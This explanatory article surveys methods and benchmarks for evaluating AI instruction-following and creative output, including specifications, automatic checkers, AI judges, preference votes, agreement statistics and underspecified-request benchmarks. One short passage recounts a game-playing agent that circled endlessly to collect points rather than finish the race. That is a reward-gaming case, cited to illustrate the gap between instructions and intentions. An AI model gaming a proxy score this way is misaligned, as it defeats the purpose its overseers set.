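# Evaluating AI instruction-following and creative work with automatic checks and human judgement

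## What is being evaluated, and the ways to score it

Evaluating instruction-following means measuring how well an AI system's answers satisfy people's requests. For a sum or a factual question, an evaluator can compare the answer with a known correct one. A request for a poem, a logo or a speech has no single correct answer, so the evaluator must first decide what counts as success, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

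The request "write a short, warm toast for my sister's wedding" contains four *constraints*, which are single stated requirements on the answer: it should be a toast, for that wedding, short, and warm. The request leaves open how short the toast should be, whether the sibling will speak at the dinner or write in a card, and whether the family enjoys teasing. A request is *underspecified* when it leaves open something that affects whether the answer will satisfy the person asking. Nearly every request for creative work is underspecified in this sense.

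The sibling still has firm expectations on some of these open points. For example, the toast should leave out the sister's former fiancé, but few people would think to add that to the request. An expectation that a person holds but does not state is an *implicit requirement*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, describes a similar category. Its example is a programmer who expects code to stay in its current language and might never think to mention it. *Interpretation* is working out what a request means where its words leave that open.

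Here is one answer a system might return:

> Good evening, everyone. Marriage is a journey, and today two wonderful people begin theirs. My sister has always had the biggest heart in any room, and now she has found someone whose heart matches it. May your home be full of laughter, your days full of love, and your years together long. Please raise your glasses to the happy couple!

On any ordinary reading, the toast does what the sibling said, since it is sixty words long, kind throughout, and plainly a wedding toast for a sister. It also mostly fits what the sibling meant, because someone could say it aloud to a room without stumbling. It contains no fact about this particular sister, but the request supplied none, and an invented childhood memory would have been worse. The toast is not very good, though, because any brother or sister could read it at any wedding.

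Other speeches could also do well on some of these questions and badly on others. "We love you. Cheers!" is short and warm, but the guests would expect more. A four-minute tribute built around one well-told story might be the best speech of the evening, even though it breaks the instruction to be short.

The question of quality is also ambiguous. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between "goodness-of-a-kind" and all-things-considered preferences. For example, a nervous speaker may know that one toast is better as a toast but choose a plainer one that is easier to deliver.

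Some requests also prescribe a method, as when an auditor tells an assistant to open every file individually. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) surveyed about 75 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) and found none that measured whether a system followed the user's prescribed method. A request to write a toast doesn't prescribe a method, so only the finished text can be scored.

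### Instructions, intentions and preferences

The practical questions rest on an argument about what an AI system ought to be faithful to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) set out six possible targets: the person's instructions, their expressed intentions, their revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they prefer), the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their objective interests, and moral values.

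Gabriel's objection to instructions is that an AI may follow them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score drove in circles indefinitely, collecting points and never finishing the race. Points were a proxy for what the designers wanted, but the best way to earn them was not the best way to race. Gabriel calls the difference between an instruction's words and its purpose the "instruction-intention gap", and thinks that closing it may require a full model of human language and the culture behind it.

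Intentions can also fail, since a person may intend something misinformed or harmful. Preferences have the advantage that an observer can see people's choices, but many different sets of wants could explain the same choice. People also choose things that hurt them, and those who have had little learn not to want more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to. A sibling choosing between two toasts may pick the more flattering one, then regret it days later when giving the toast.

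A single answer can meet one target and miss another. The three-word declaration of love follows the instruction but misses the intention. The sample toast follows the instruction and serves the intention tolerably, but the sibling would probably prefer a livelier one. The targets beyond preference matter less often for a toast, but a speech that humiliates the groom's mother could miss them even if it is what the sibling asked for, meant and preferred.

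Scoring also depends on whose instruction takes priority when two conflict. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests from OpenAI. In one, a developer sets up a bot to always reply with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. Only a single haiku passes, because OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'.

The large developers say they want more than literal obedience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs its models to consider the intent behind the wording. If the intent is unclear, they should give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. Anthropic wants requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, and one who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed.

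Models have become fairly good at inferring what a speaker leaves unsaid, but they sometimes do it when they should not. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had models carry out building instructions from two kinds of speaker. One left out details that the context made plain, and GPT filled them in as the context suggested in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. The other meant her words literally. Even when feedback suggested that guessing from context was likely to be a mistake, Claude still guessed in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Good interpretation depends on who is speaking, and a score based only on the wording cannot take that into account.

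### Three ways of scoring the sample toast

To score an answer, an evaluator needs a *specification*, which is the list of requirements the answer is scored against, whether or not the model saw that list. The specification for the toast might require that it be at most 100 words long, contain the word "sister", be warm, and include something that could only be about this couple.

A *checker* is a program that reads an answer and returns pass or fail for one constraint, and it always returns the same result for the same answer. The sample toast passes a word-count check, with 60 words, and a search for "sister". To check for warmth, a programmer might count words such as "love" and "heart". The sample would pass that check too, but so would "I would love to have liked the groom", which isn't warm.

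A *rubric item* is a yes-or-no criterion in ordinary language that a person or an AI judge applies. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to grade answers or choose between them. "Is the toast warm?" would very likely get a yes. "Does it include something that could only be about this couple?" should get a no, although a lenient judge might give credit for "the biggest heart in any room". Because an AI judge can score the same response differently each time, Guo and Wolfe have their judge score each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7. They take the median and count the response as compliant only if it is 6 or 7.

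In a *preference vote*, a person chooses between two answers to the same request. If the sample were paired with a toast of the same length that truthfully mentioned how the couple met, most people would presumably choose the other toast. The vote doesn't show why a person chose an answer. It also only compares the two answers, so the sample could beat a terrible toast without being good. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from anonymous models, collects many such votes. Developers also use votes to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts which answer people would choose and can score new answers without more human votes.

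The same sixty words therefore pass two checks, meet some rubric items but not others, and probably lose the vote. These results are compatible because each method measures something different. The checks cover part of what the sibling said. Rubric items can cover some of what the sibling meant, if someone thought to write it down. A vote reflects everything the voter notices, including things unrelated to the request.

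The score also depends on how an evaluator combines the results. The *task-level pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every constraint. The sample toast fails by this measure because it meets only three of the four constraints.

### Why programs took over part of the job

Until about 2023, researchers mostly had people score open-ended answers, though some had begun to use other language models. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, objected to both methods. They argued that human evaluation is slow and expensive, and may give different results with different annotators, while an AI judge's accuracy depends on the model it uses. Their benchmark, IFEval, avoids these problems by using only instructions that a program can verify, such as a word count. It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because,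 they argued, these have no clear standard.

Evidence supported the suspicion about AI judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported good overall agreement between AI judges and people, but it also found that every judge it tested had a strong position bias, meaning that the verdict depended on which answer came first. It also described a bias towards longer answers. More recently, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that judges built on 2026 language models hardly ever change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Bias is therefore a weaker reason to prefer programs than it was in 2023, but cost and repeatability still favour them.

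Most language-model benchmarks still score answers against a fixed key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer, 17.1% on AI judges and 13.0% on human ratings.

### Repeatable scores and valid ones

A checker is *deterministic*, meaning that the same answer always gets the same verdict. AI judges are not reliably deterministic, even when an evaluator tries to make them so. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed each judge to one model version, set its temperature (the control for randomness in its output) to zero, and ran it ten times over identical answers. The main judge's verdicts flipped at a rate of about 5%, and the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the four judges. The main judge's flips largely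 averaged out, so the set of models at the top stayed the same in all ten runs, but there is no such averaging when someone compares two close answers to one request.

Repeatability is useful, but it does not guarantee *validity*, which is whether a score measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a test has to stand in for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A deterministic check can be wrong every time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks make a simple text comparison fail, so the program marks a good answer wrong on every run.

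An AI judge can make the same mistake consistently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes point out in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. They tested 21 AI judges and found two with both self-agreement above 0.95 and a marked position bias. For the worse of the two, Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

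A deterministic check can also be valid. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use websites, found that its carefully written programs matched an AI judge's verdicts 99.87% of the time. Its tasks involve little ambiguity, though, unlike the toast. Evaluators generally look for evidence of validity less often than they should. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered any.

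One common form of evidence is *agreement*, how often two judges reach the same verdict. Raw agreement is simply the percentage of matching verdicts. It can mislead, because two judges who pass nearly everything will match often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and an AI judge each pass 90 toasts out of 100 and give the same verdict on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is a good deal less impressive than 90%. On MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that the judge with the highest kappa had raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. (The raw figure leaves out pairs that people had called ties.)

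Kappa can err in the opposite direction, understating agreement when nearly all answers pass. If each judge fails only one toast in 100, and they fail different ones, raw agreement is 98% but kappa is slightly below zero. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reported low kappas when testing whether AI judges repeat their own verdicts on instruction-following, and attributed them to lopsided data rather than real disagreement. It is better to report both figures, along with the share of answers that passed. Even high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since two judges can both overrate clichés like "marriage is a journey".

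### The order of the work

To score toasts, an evaluator first has to turn the nine-word request into a specification, because neither a program nor a judge can apply a requirement that nobody has written down. The evaluator then needs to know what a score against that specification would measure. It measures how well a model follows instructions if the model has read the whole specification, and how well it interprets the request if it has seen only the nine words. Next, the evaluator writes checkers for the requirements a program can test and audits the checkers' mistakes.

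The evaluator next looks for toasts that pass every check but would still embarrass the sibling. Those failures show what the rubric items must cover. The evaluator also needs to compare the verdicts of the AI judge that applies the rubric with human verdicts. Preference votes come late because people's time is expensive and is better used on qualities that no written criterion has caught. The evaluator turns the votes into a ranking with a statistical model, and only then decides whether to combine the checks, rubric scores and votes into one number, and which claims each of them can support.

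## Turning a vague request into a specification

An evaluator can turn the sibling's nine-word request into a specification in four steps: list what the sibling said, list what they probably meant, split both lists into single requirements, and decide how to check each one. The second step takes the most guesswork.

### From nine words to a table

The first list contains the request's four constraints, but the second could go on indefinitely. The sibling presumably wants the toast to be in English, to hold the guests' attention and not to offend them. An evaluator needs a rule for deciding which unstated wishes matter. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *FDE-Bench* from 49 business projects in which engineers had talked with customers to find out what a vague request required. They kept an unstated requirement only if the original request and data did not settle it and the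 answer could change what counted as a workable or acceptable solution. That left 266 requirements, an average of between five and six per project. One warehouse customer, for example, wanted each stack to hold "one product type" where possible, but didn't mention that two batches of the same product also counted as mixed.

By this rule, the specification leaves out "in English" because the request already settles it, and what the guests will be drinking because it makes no difference to the toast. The point about the former fiancé stays in, because the request doesn't mention him and a toast that did would be unusable. Suppose the evaluator asks the sibling about the remaining open points and learns that the sibling will speak at the dinner for under a minute, and that the couple met on a delayed train.

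The evaluator next splits "short" into two requirements, at most 100 words and at least 40. The minimum rules out "We love you. Cheers!" The sibling gave only a loose upper limit and no lower one, so the evaluator chose both numbers. Another evaluator might reasonably have chosen 120 and 50.

Splitting matters because "Is it warm and personal?" has no clear yes-or-no answer when a toast is warm but generic. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asked for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive and half negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It became eight questions, and one two-sentence review was enough for a "no" on the question about length. Splitting has no natural stopping point, though. One of the eight questions asks whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten different customers,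 which is arguably two requirements.

Where the evaluator stops also affects the score. Qin and colleagues report the share of all requirements that a model meets:

ratio = (requirements met, over all instructions) / (requirements, over all instructions)

Each requirement counts equally, so splitting "warm" into "warm towards the sister" and "warm towards her partner" doubles the weight of warmth. The split doesn't change the task-level pass rate, because an answer meets both parts exactly when it meets the original requirement.

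The last step is to decide how to check each requirement. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) sorts its library of 642 rules for coding agents into three classes: "deterministic" rules that a program can check, "rubric" rules that an AI judge can check against written criteria, and "subjective" rules that only people can judge. The same classes work for the toast. The finished specification is below, with verdicts on the sixty-word sample toast.

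| Requirement | Said or meant | Check | Sample toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a wedding toast | Said | Rubric | Pass |
| Contains the word "sister" | Said, roughly | Program | Pass |
| Has at most 100 words | Said, as "short" | Program | Pass |
| Has at least 40 words | Meant | Program | Pass |
| Is warm | Said | Rubric | Pass |
| Includes something that could only be about this couple | Meant | Rubric | Fail |
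| States no fact about the couple that the sibling did not supply | Meant | Rubric | Pass |
| Leaves out the former fiancé | Meant | Program for his name, rubric for allusions | Pass |
| Is easy to say aloud | Meant | Rubric | Pass |
| Sounds like this sibling | Meant | Human taste | Not scored |
| Is moving | Meant | Human taste | Not scored |

The sample meets eight of the nine scored requirements, a ratio of 0.89, but it counts as a failure in the task-level pass rate.

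The rows are not equally important. Naming the former fiancé in the toast would be a much worse failure than running to 104 words. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web pages, links each specification to its criteria and records how each criterion is judged and whether it is mandatory. Its scorer also rejects a rubric that doesn't match the version of the specification in use. The same check would help here, since scores from before and after a change in the word limit are not comparable.

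Labelling a requirement "rubric" means that a judge can give a verdict on it, but two judges may disagree. Programs alone decided 13.3% of the verdicts that Huang and colleagues collected on coding agents, and the rest involved an AI judge. When they replaced the judge, GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.7, the two models agreed on 62.1% of 116 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.163.

### Who writes the specification

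The sibling knows the most about what the toast needs but may still be bad at writing it down. Li and colleagues observed that people who know their business rules from experience struggle to put them into words, so they had the engineer who had delivered each project write up the requirements from the discussions with the customer. Other reviewers then compared that list with the solution the customer had accepted. Experts are expensive, though, and relying on them can limit a benchmark's size. Qin and colleagues had one expert write each instruction and its questions and a second approve them, and they say this manual work is why their benchmark could not easily grow.

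An AI model can do the same job cheaply. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, used GPT-4o to split each instruction into yes-or-no requirements. The prompt required GPT-4o to derive them strictly from the instruction "without inference", which stops it from inventing wishes but also rules out every implicit requirement. For the toast, this procedure would return little more than the "said" rows of the table and would leave "short" undefined. Even without that restriction, no model could have supplied the detail about the former fiancé, because only the family knows about him.

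A compromise is to have an AI draft the criteria and people correct them. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected questions with pictures from Korean online forums. A model turned a human answer to each question into a checklist of one to five criteria, and seven annotators then rewrote the unclear ones and deleted any that the question and picture did not support. This works well when a good answer already exists to draw on, but a request for a new wedding toast doesn't come with one.

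The benchmark's author can also invent a user and decide what that user wants. The specification is then complete by definition, and there is no real user who could say it misstates what they wanted.

### What the model gets to see

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, took this last route for agents that operate phone apps, and they give a compact notation for what a request leaves out. Let U be the user's full intent, written as a set of single requirements. Let I be the instruction the agent receives, and S(I) the requirements that can be read off it. The gap G is what remains:

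G = U \ S(I)

The backslash means "with these removed". If the gap is empty, the agent only has to carry out what it has read, but otherwise it has to ask or guess.

Sun and colleagues use a McDonald's order as their running example. The user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The meal is the *anchor*, the requirement that determines the kind of task. The drink is an option that the app makes the user choose, and the ice is a setting with a default value, buried in a menu. Sun and colleagues turn this one intent into instructions at four levels of clarity. The first lists every step in the app, and the second gives all the requirements but no steps. The third, "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal", keeps only the anchor, and the fourth, "Order a hamburger meal", omits even that. The sibling's request is at the third level because it includes the anchor, a toast. "Help me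 with something for my sister's wedding" would be at the fourth.

The notation fits the toast example less well than the burger example. S(I) contains "short", while U contains "at most 100 words", and membership in a set can't show that the request partly states a requirement. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the list of requirements first and then removing information to get the instruction, so they know exactly what is missing. When a request comes from a real person, the evaluator has to reconstruct U and can only estimate the gap.

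They also make sure that a lucky guess doesn't pass. Whenever the instruction omits a setting, the user wants something other than the app's default. If the default is Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. The toast's specification breaks this rule in the row that requires leaving out the former fiancé. A model that has never heard of him will leave him out without trying, so the row only tests something if the model has seen his name, perhaps in a page of notes about the sister's life.

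An evaluator who has written a specification can show it to the model, hide it, or let the model discover it by asking questions. Li and colleagues tested all three approaches with eight AI systems on 20 of their projects. A system scored 1.0 for matching the solution the customer had accepted and zero for breaking a hard rule. The systems averaged between 0.12 and 0.20 with the requirements hidden, between 0.29 and 0.60 when they could question a simulated customer, and between 0.45 and 0.79 with complete information.

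Systems that asked questions did worse than systems given every requirement, mainly because they did not ask about everything. In the full set of projects, their questions covered 45% to 85% of the missing requirements, and at least 60% of the questions matched no requirement. The omissions hurt performance because requirements interact. On four projects, Li and colleagues gave one system random portions of the answers. It scored 0.06 with none of them, 0.35 with half and 0.87 with all, and the last quarter of the answers produced half of the improvement.

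Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that showing a model every requirement does not consistently help, because models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once and because requirements can conflict. They also found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, but prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who kept only requirements that nobody could work out from the request, which are the ones most worth stating. Stating an obvious requirement, such as that a wedding toast should be about a wedding, gives the model one more instruction to follow without any benefit.

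When a model can ask questions in these benchmarks, another model with the full list of requirements usually answers them. The simulated user in Sun and colleagues' tests reveals a requirement only when asked about it. It replies "No Preference" when the list doesn't cover the question, and refuses to help with trivial matters such as whether to press a button. To see how much asking contributed, Sun and colleagues took tasks with missing details that one agent had completed and reran them without the option to ask. The agent completed none of them. This result follows largely from the test design, since every omitted setting required a value other than the default.

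For the toast, the evaluator could show the model the nine words and let it ask the sibling for the rest. A model that asked how the couple met would learn about the train.

### Four ways to build a benchmark

A benchmark needs hundreds of tasks like the toast example. Researchers have built them by splitting requests, adding constraints, removing information, or rewriting the requests.

Qin and colleagues split an instruction into requirements for scoring without changing the instruction itself, so every requirement is one that its writer included. The method covers only explicit intentions, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A specification made this way from the sibling's request would not mention train journeys or old boyfriends.

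Adding constraints works in the other direction, starting with a plain topic and attaching requirements until the task is hard enough. FollowBench, which Qin and colleagues contrast with their own work, adds them one at a time to create levels of difficulty, and IFEval adds only those that a program can verify. For its harder tasks, XIFBench combines a core instruction with constraints that GPT-4o brainstormed. Some of these contained several requirements and had to be split. A toast built this way might have to contain exactly three commas and avoid the letter Z. Such a task is easy to score and leaves almost nothing to interpret, but it doesn't resemble what people ask for when they need a toast.

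Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, started with complete, long tasks from three existing benchmarks for AI agents and had a model identify pieces of information that could be removed. The model scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on *criticality* (how badly the task would fail without it) and on *guessability* (how easily an agent could recover it). They then ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability). In the toast's specification, the detail about the former fiancé would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while "is a wedding toast" would score 0 if the request still mentioned a speech at a wedding dinner.

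They tried three strategies for removing a piece. In one task, an agent is told to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and is given the exact colour code. The table shows how each strategy changes that instruction and how it would change the toast's word limit. The last column gives the share of altered office tasks on which the agent, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded at least once in three attempts.

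| Strategy | Spreadsheet colour | Toast length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | No colour mentioned | "Write a toast" | 29.6% |
| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | "Write a toast of a certain length" | 19.2% |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "Write a toast of a suitable length" | 27.5% |

Replacing the information with a vague reference hurt performance the most. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume confidently that it knows which file, whereas a plain omission is easier to notice. This is plausible, but it rests on one model and variants of only 13 original tasks. The results also don't carry over directly to creative work, since "a suitable length" is a good enough instruction for a toast, even though it wouldn't be for a task where a hidden program expects one exact value.

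Deletion can also go wrong by producing a different but complete task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has done what it was told. Pu and colleagues therefore ran each altered task several times. If every attempt failed but all reached the same result, an AI judge decided whether the agent had correctly completed a new task, and they discarded the cases where it had. Cutting "short" from the sibling's request would produce such a case, because "a warm toast for my sister's wedding" is an ordinary request that is complete without it.

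The final collection has 285 altered tasks. Averaged over the models tested, success on tasks that use external tools fell from 96% to 44% when information was missing, and recovered to 73% when the agents could ask a simulated user. On office tasks the figures were 66%, 30% and 37%, and on code repair 91%, 73% and 79%. These drops don't measure how much vagueness lowers success in ordinary use. Pu and colleagues chose the mix of tasks, and they included half of the external-tool tasks because agents had failed every attempt without the missing information.

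Researchers can also do the reverse and rewrite vague questions to make them explicit. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) looked at four well-known sets of factual questions. The question in their title doesn't specify which championship, which year, or what counts as rich. The answer key gives Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is sensible if "the championship" means England's second division, the Championship.

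One study sorted vague questions into four types. A question can lack a necessary part ("what's the capital?"), use a word with several referents ("the Giants"), leave the perspective open (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily), or leave the standard open ("the best smartwatches"). A request for something "short" or "warm" also leaves the standard open. An AI classifier labelled 16% to 53% of the questions as underspecified, depending on the question set. These shares are rough, since the classifier matched experts' labels only 77% of the time.

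When a model rewrote the vague questions, GPT-4o's scores rose by 7.8 to 20.3 points across all four sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.4 to 11.2 points on three sets and lost 1.6 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, most of which already contain all the information needed to answer them. The model doing the rewriting had seen the correct answers, so the researchers treat the gains as an upper bound. Without the answers, it would sometimes have clarified a question incorrectly.

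Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 653 real questions. In one, someone had posted a photo of a ceiling and asked, "How do I remove this?" The explicit version asks how to detach the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook. A model was told to write the explicit versions by replacing words like "this" while keeping the original scope, and three people checked them against the pictures. Six models improved by 7.8 to 21.7 points, with GPT-5 going from 48.0% to 57.6%. The smallest model gained the most. Web search helped less, as GPT-5 with search on the original questions did slightly worse than GPT-5 without it on the explicit ones.

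Part of this gain probably came from describing the picture in words rather than from clarifying the request, because the rewriting model had to do both. For one screenshot of a video game, the user had mentioned only "those 3 baby dragons", but the rewriting model named the game, so a model reading the explicit version no longer had to recognise it. Even so, both studies suggest that a model can lose many points on a benchmark because of how people phrased the questions.

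### Lost readings and lost requirements

A rewritten question has one right answer because someone has chosen one reading of the original. One question in Huang and colleagues' study of factual questions asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong for naming Wagner. A rewriter that can see the answer key has to reword the question to ask about Mendelssohn's piece, which makes Wagner a wrong answer.

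The toast's specification does the same thing. Once the sibling has said "at the dinner", a lovely text for a card fails. That is fair if the sibling chose the setting, but if the evaluator chose it for them, good answers that the original request allowed will lose marks. Pu and colleagues exclude requests with several valid readings from their benchmark and keep only those with missing information. This makes scoring cleaner, but it leaves out much of what people want from creative work.

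Users form some wishes only after the evaluator has written the list. The sibling may realize only on reading a draft that the toast needs a joke about the sister's driving. Sun and colleagues faced this problem with tasks like browsing nearby shops, where people decide as they look. They replaced the open choice with a preset one, as though the user had already decided. They left out tasks in which an agent would express a feeling about something the user had not yet seen, such as liking a post. Li and colleagues note as a related limitation that their simulated customer, unlike real ones, never changes its requirements after seeing a draft.

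Other requirements are left out because nobody can word them clearly enough. Qin and colleagues criticise their own easier tasks for asking whether a hotel questionnaire is "helpful", because people could not agree on what that meant, and they wrote their harder set partly to avoid such terms. Choi and colleagues removed almost half of their raw material in a first screening for questions that were unsafe, too subjective or likely to become outdated. The clearest example is in the coding rules of Huang and colleagues, where the "subjective" class, with "aesthetic fluency" as its example, is "currently unused in scoring". A rule also had to be verifiable to enter their library. This does little harm in a test of coding agents, where fluency is a side issue, but the two unscored rows in the toast's table, "sounds like this sibling" and "is moving", probably describe what the guests will remember.

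The alternative is open-ended assessment, in which a judge sees only the request and the answer, without a list, and decides how good the answer is. The judge can then accept either a card or a speech, reward a joke that nobody thought to ask for, and notice that a toast is dull. But judges disagree. Qin and colleagues had three experts score answers to 50 instructions, first with a single mark from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions. The researchers used each set of scores to work out which of two models had done better. Agreement between the experts, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.284 with the single mark and 0.532 with the questions.

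Qin and colleagues rightly take the higher agreement as a sign of greater reliability, but it doesn't show that the questions came closer to what people wanted. Experts may have disagreed over the single mark partly through carelessness and partly because they read the instruction differently or valued different things in the answer. The questions reduce both kinds of disagreement, because their writers had already chosen one reading of the instruction and left out what was hard to define.

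An evaluator can preserve some of the request's openness by writing one specification for a dinner speech and another for a card, and passing any toast that meets either. The number of specifications grows quickly, since three open points with two readings each already require eight.

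## Testing whether a benchmark measures obedience or interpretation

When a model can see the specification it is scored against, the score measures *execution*, meaning how well the model carries out those requirements. If the specification is hidden, the score also depends on how well the model guesses what is required. If the model can ask questions, the score also depends on its ability to ask useful ones.

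A single pass rate cannot separate obedience from interpretation. A model that meets every requirement on 45% of vague requests may be careless, or it may follow instructions well but guess badly at what the user meant.

### Running the same tasks three ways

An evaluator can find out whether a benchmark measures obedience or interpretation by running the same tasks with full instructions, with vague instructions, and with vague instructions plus the chance to ask questions, then scoring all the answers against the same specification. LHAW, for instance, includes all three conditions. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model passes 80 of 100 short writing tasks when given every requirement, 45 when given only the request, and 70 when given only the request but allowed to question a simulated user.

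The 20% that fail with everything stated are failures of execution. Leaving the requirements unstated costs another 35 points, and questions win back 25 of them:

share recovered by asking = (70 − 45) / (80 − 45) ≈ 0.71

The remaining 10 points come from requirements that the model never asked about, or asked about and then neglected. Another model might score 50%, 45% and 48%. It does as well as the first model on vague requests, but telling it every requirement barely helps, so its main weakness is execution.

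With a hundred tasks, the gap between 80% and 70% has a standard error of about six points if the runs are independent, so it could be chance, but the 35-point gap almost certainly isn't. The score with full information is not a strict upper limit, because models have trouble following many instructions at once, as Yang and colleagues found. A model may pass a task when given little information and fail it when given a long list of instructions. It therefore helps to count how many tasks change in each direction as well as compare the averages.

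### What happens when details disappear

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on full and vague versions of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had six vague versions, which left information ambiguous or missing about the goal (what to deliver), the context (which files or sources to use) or a constraint (what the agent must not touch). Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the work and respected all the constraints of the full task, including any that the vague version had left out.

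With full information, 76.5% of runs succeeded. The vague versions did much worse:

| Information affected | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraint | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The reasons differ. Agents mostly failed to finish when the request lacked a clear goal. When it left out the constraint, they finished 77.5% of the time, about as often as with full information, but every finished run broke the omitted constraint. Reporting only the success rate would hide this difference.

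The ranking of the models also changed. The two GPT models had the highest success rates with full information but ranked fourth and fifth out of five by average success rate on the vague versions. Scores on fully specified tasks were therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for vague ones.

AM-Bench lacks the third condition, because agents could ask questions but received no reply. Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have done. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, let C be 1 if the agent asked for information, and let F be the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. The estimated result is then

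J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Runs in which the agent asked no question keep their result, and runs in which it asked one get the average result for full information. On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with a missing constraint reaches only 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about restrictions they had no reason to suspect. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that any question gets the agent all the missing information, which did not happen with the systems Li and colleagues tested. The average ranking of the models stayed the same, though, so the GPT models did not rank lower merely because they stopped to ask questions.

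Models could also score lower on vague requests because the wording changed, rather than because information was lost. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a control for this. The researchers tested nine models as assistants that operate devices in a simulated home, car or phone, and phrased each request in eight styles. One style is conversational ("Could you dim the bedroom lamp to 20%?"), and another adds an irrelevant remark about the lamp looking old-fashioned. Scores on the two styles were broadly similar, so an irrelevant remark does little harm by itself.

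The *implicit* style removes the number: "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer." OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 36.3 points lower on such requests than on rigid, template-like ones, a relative fall of 44.7%, which implies a drop from about 81% to about 45%. But the scoring still required the original 20%, so an assistant that dimmed the lamp from 60% to 45% would fail despite doing what the user asked. Accuracy on individual device settings fell less, by 22.8 points, so many failed attempts got part of the task right.

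With long answers, the loss can be hard to see at all. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. They began with 176 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a question after reading the first answer and added something new. In 45% of cases the addition concerned scope, such as a period or a place, in 37% it was precise terminology, and in 33% it was a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. They scored the answers to both versions against the complete question and took the average difference:

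Δ = average of [score of the answer to the vague question − score of the answer to the complete question]

When a request lacked scope or precise terms, most agents' answers met significantly fewer rubric criteria. Removing preferences had less effect. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. The agents had written well-sourced reports on a broader or different question, so checking only the citations would not have revealed the problem.

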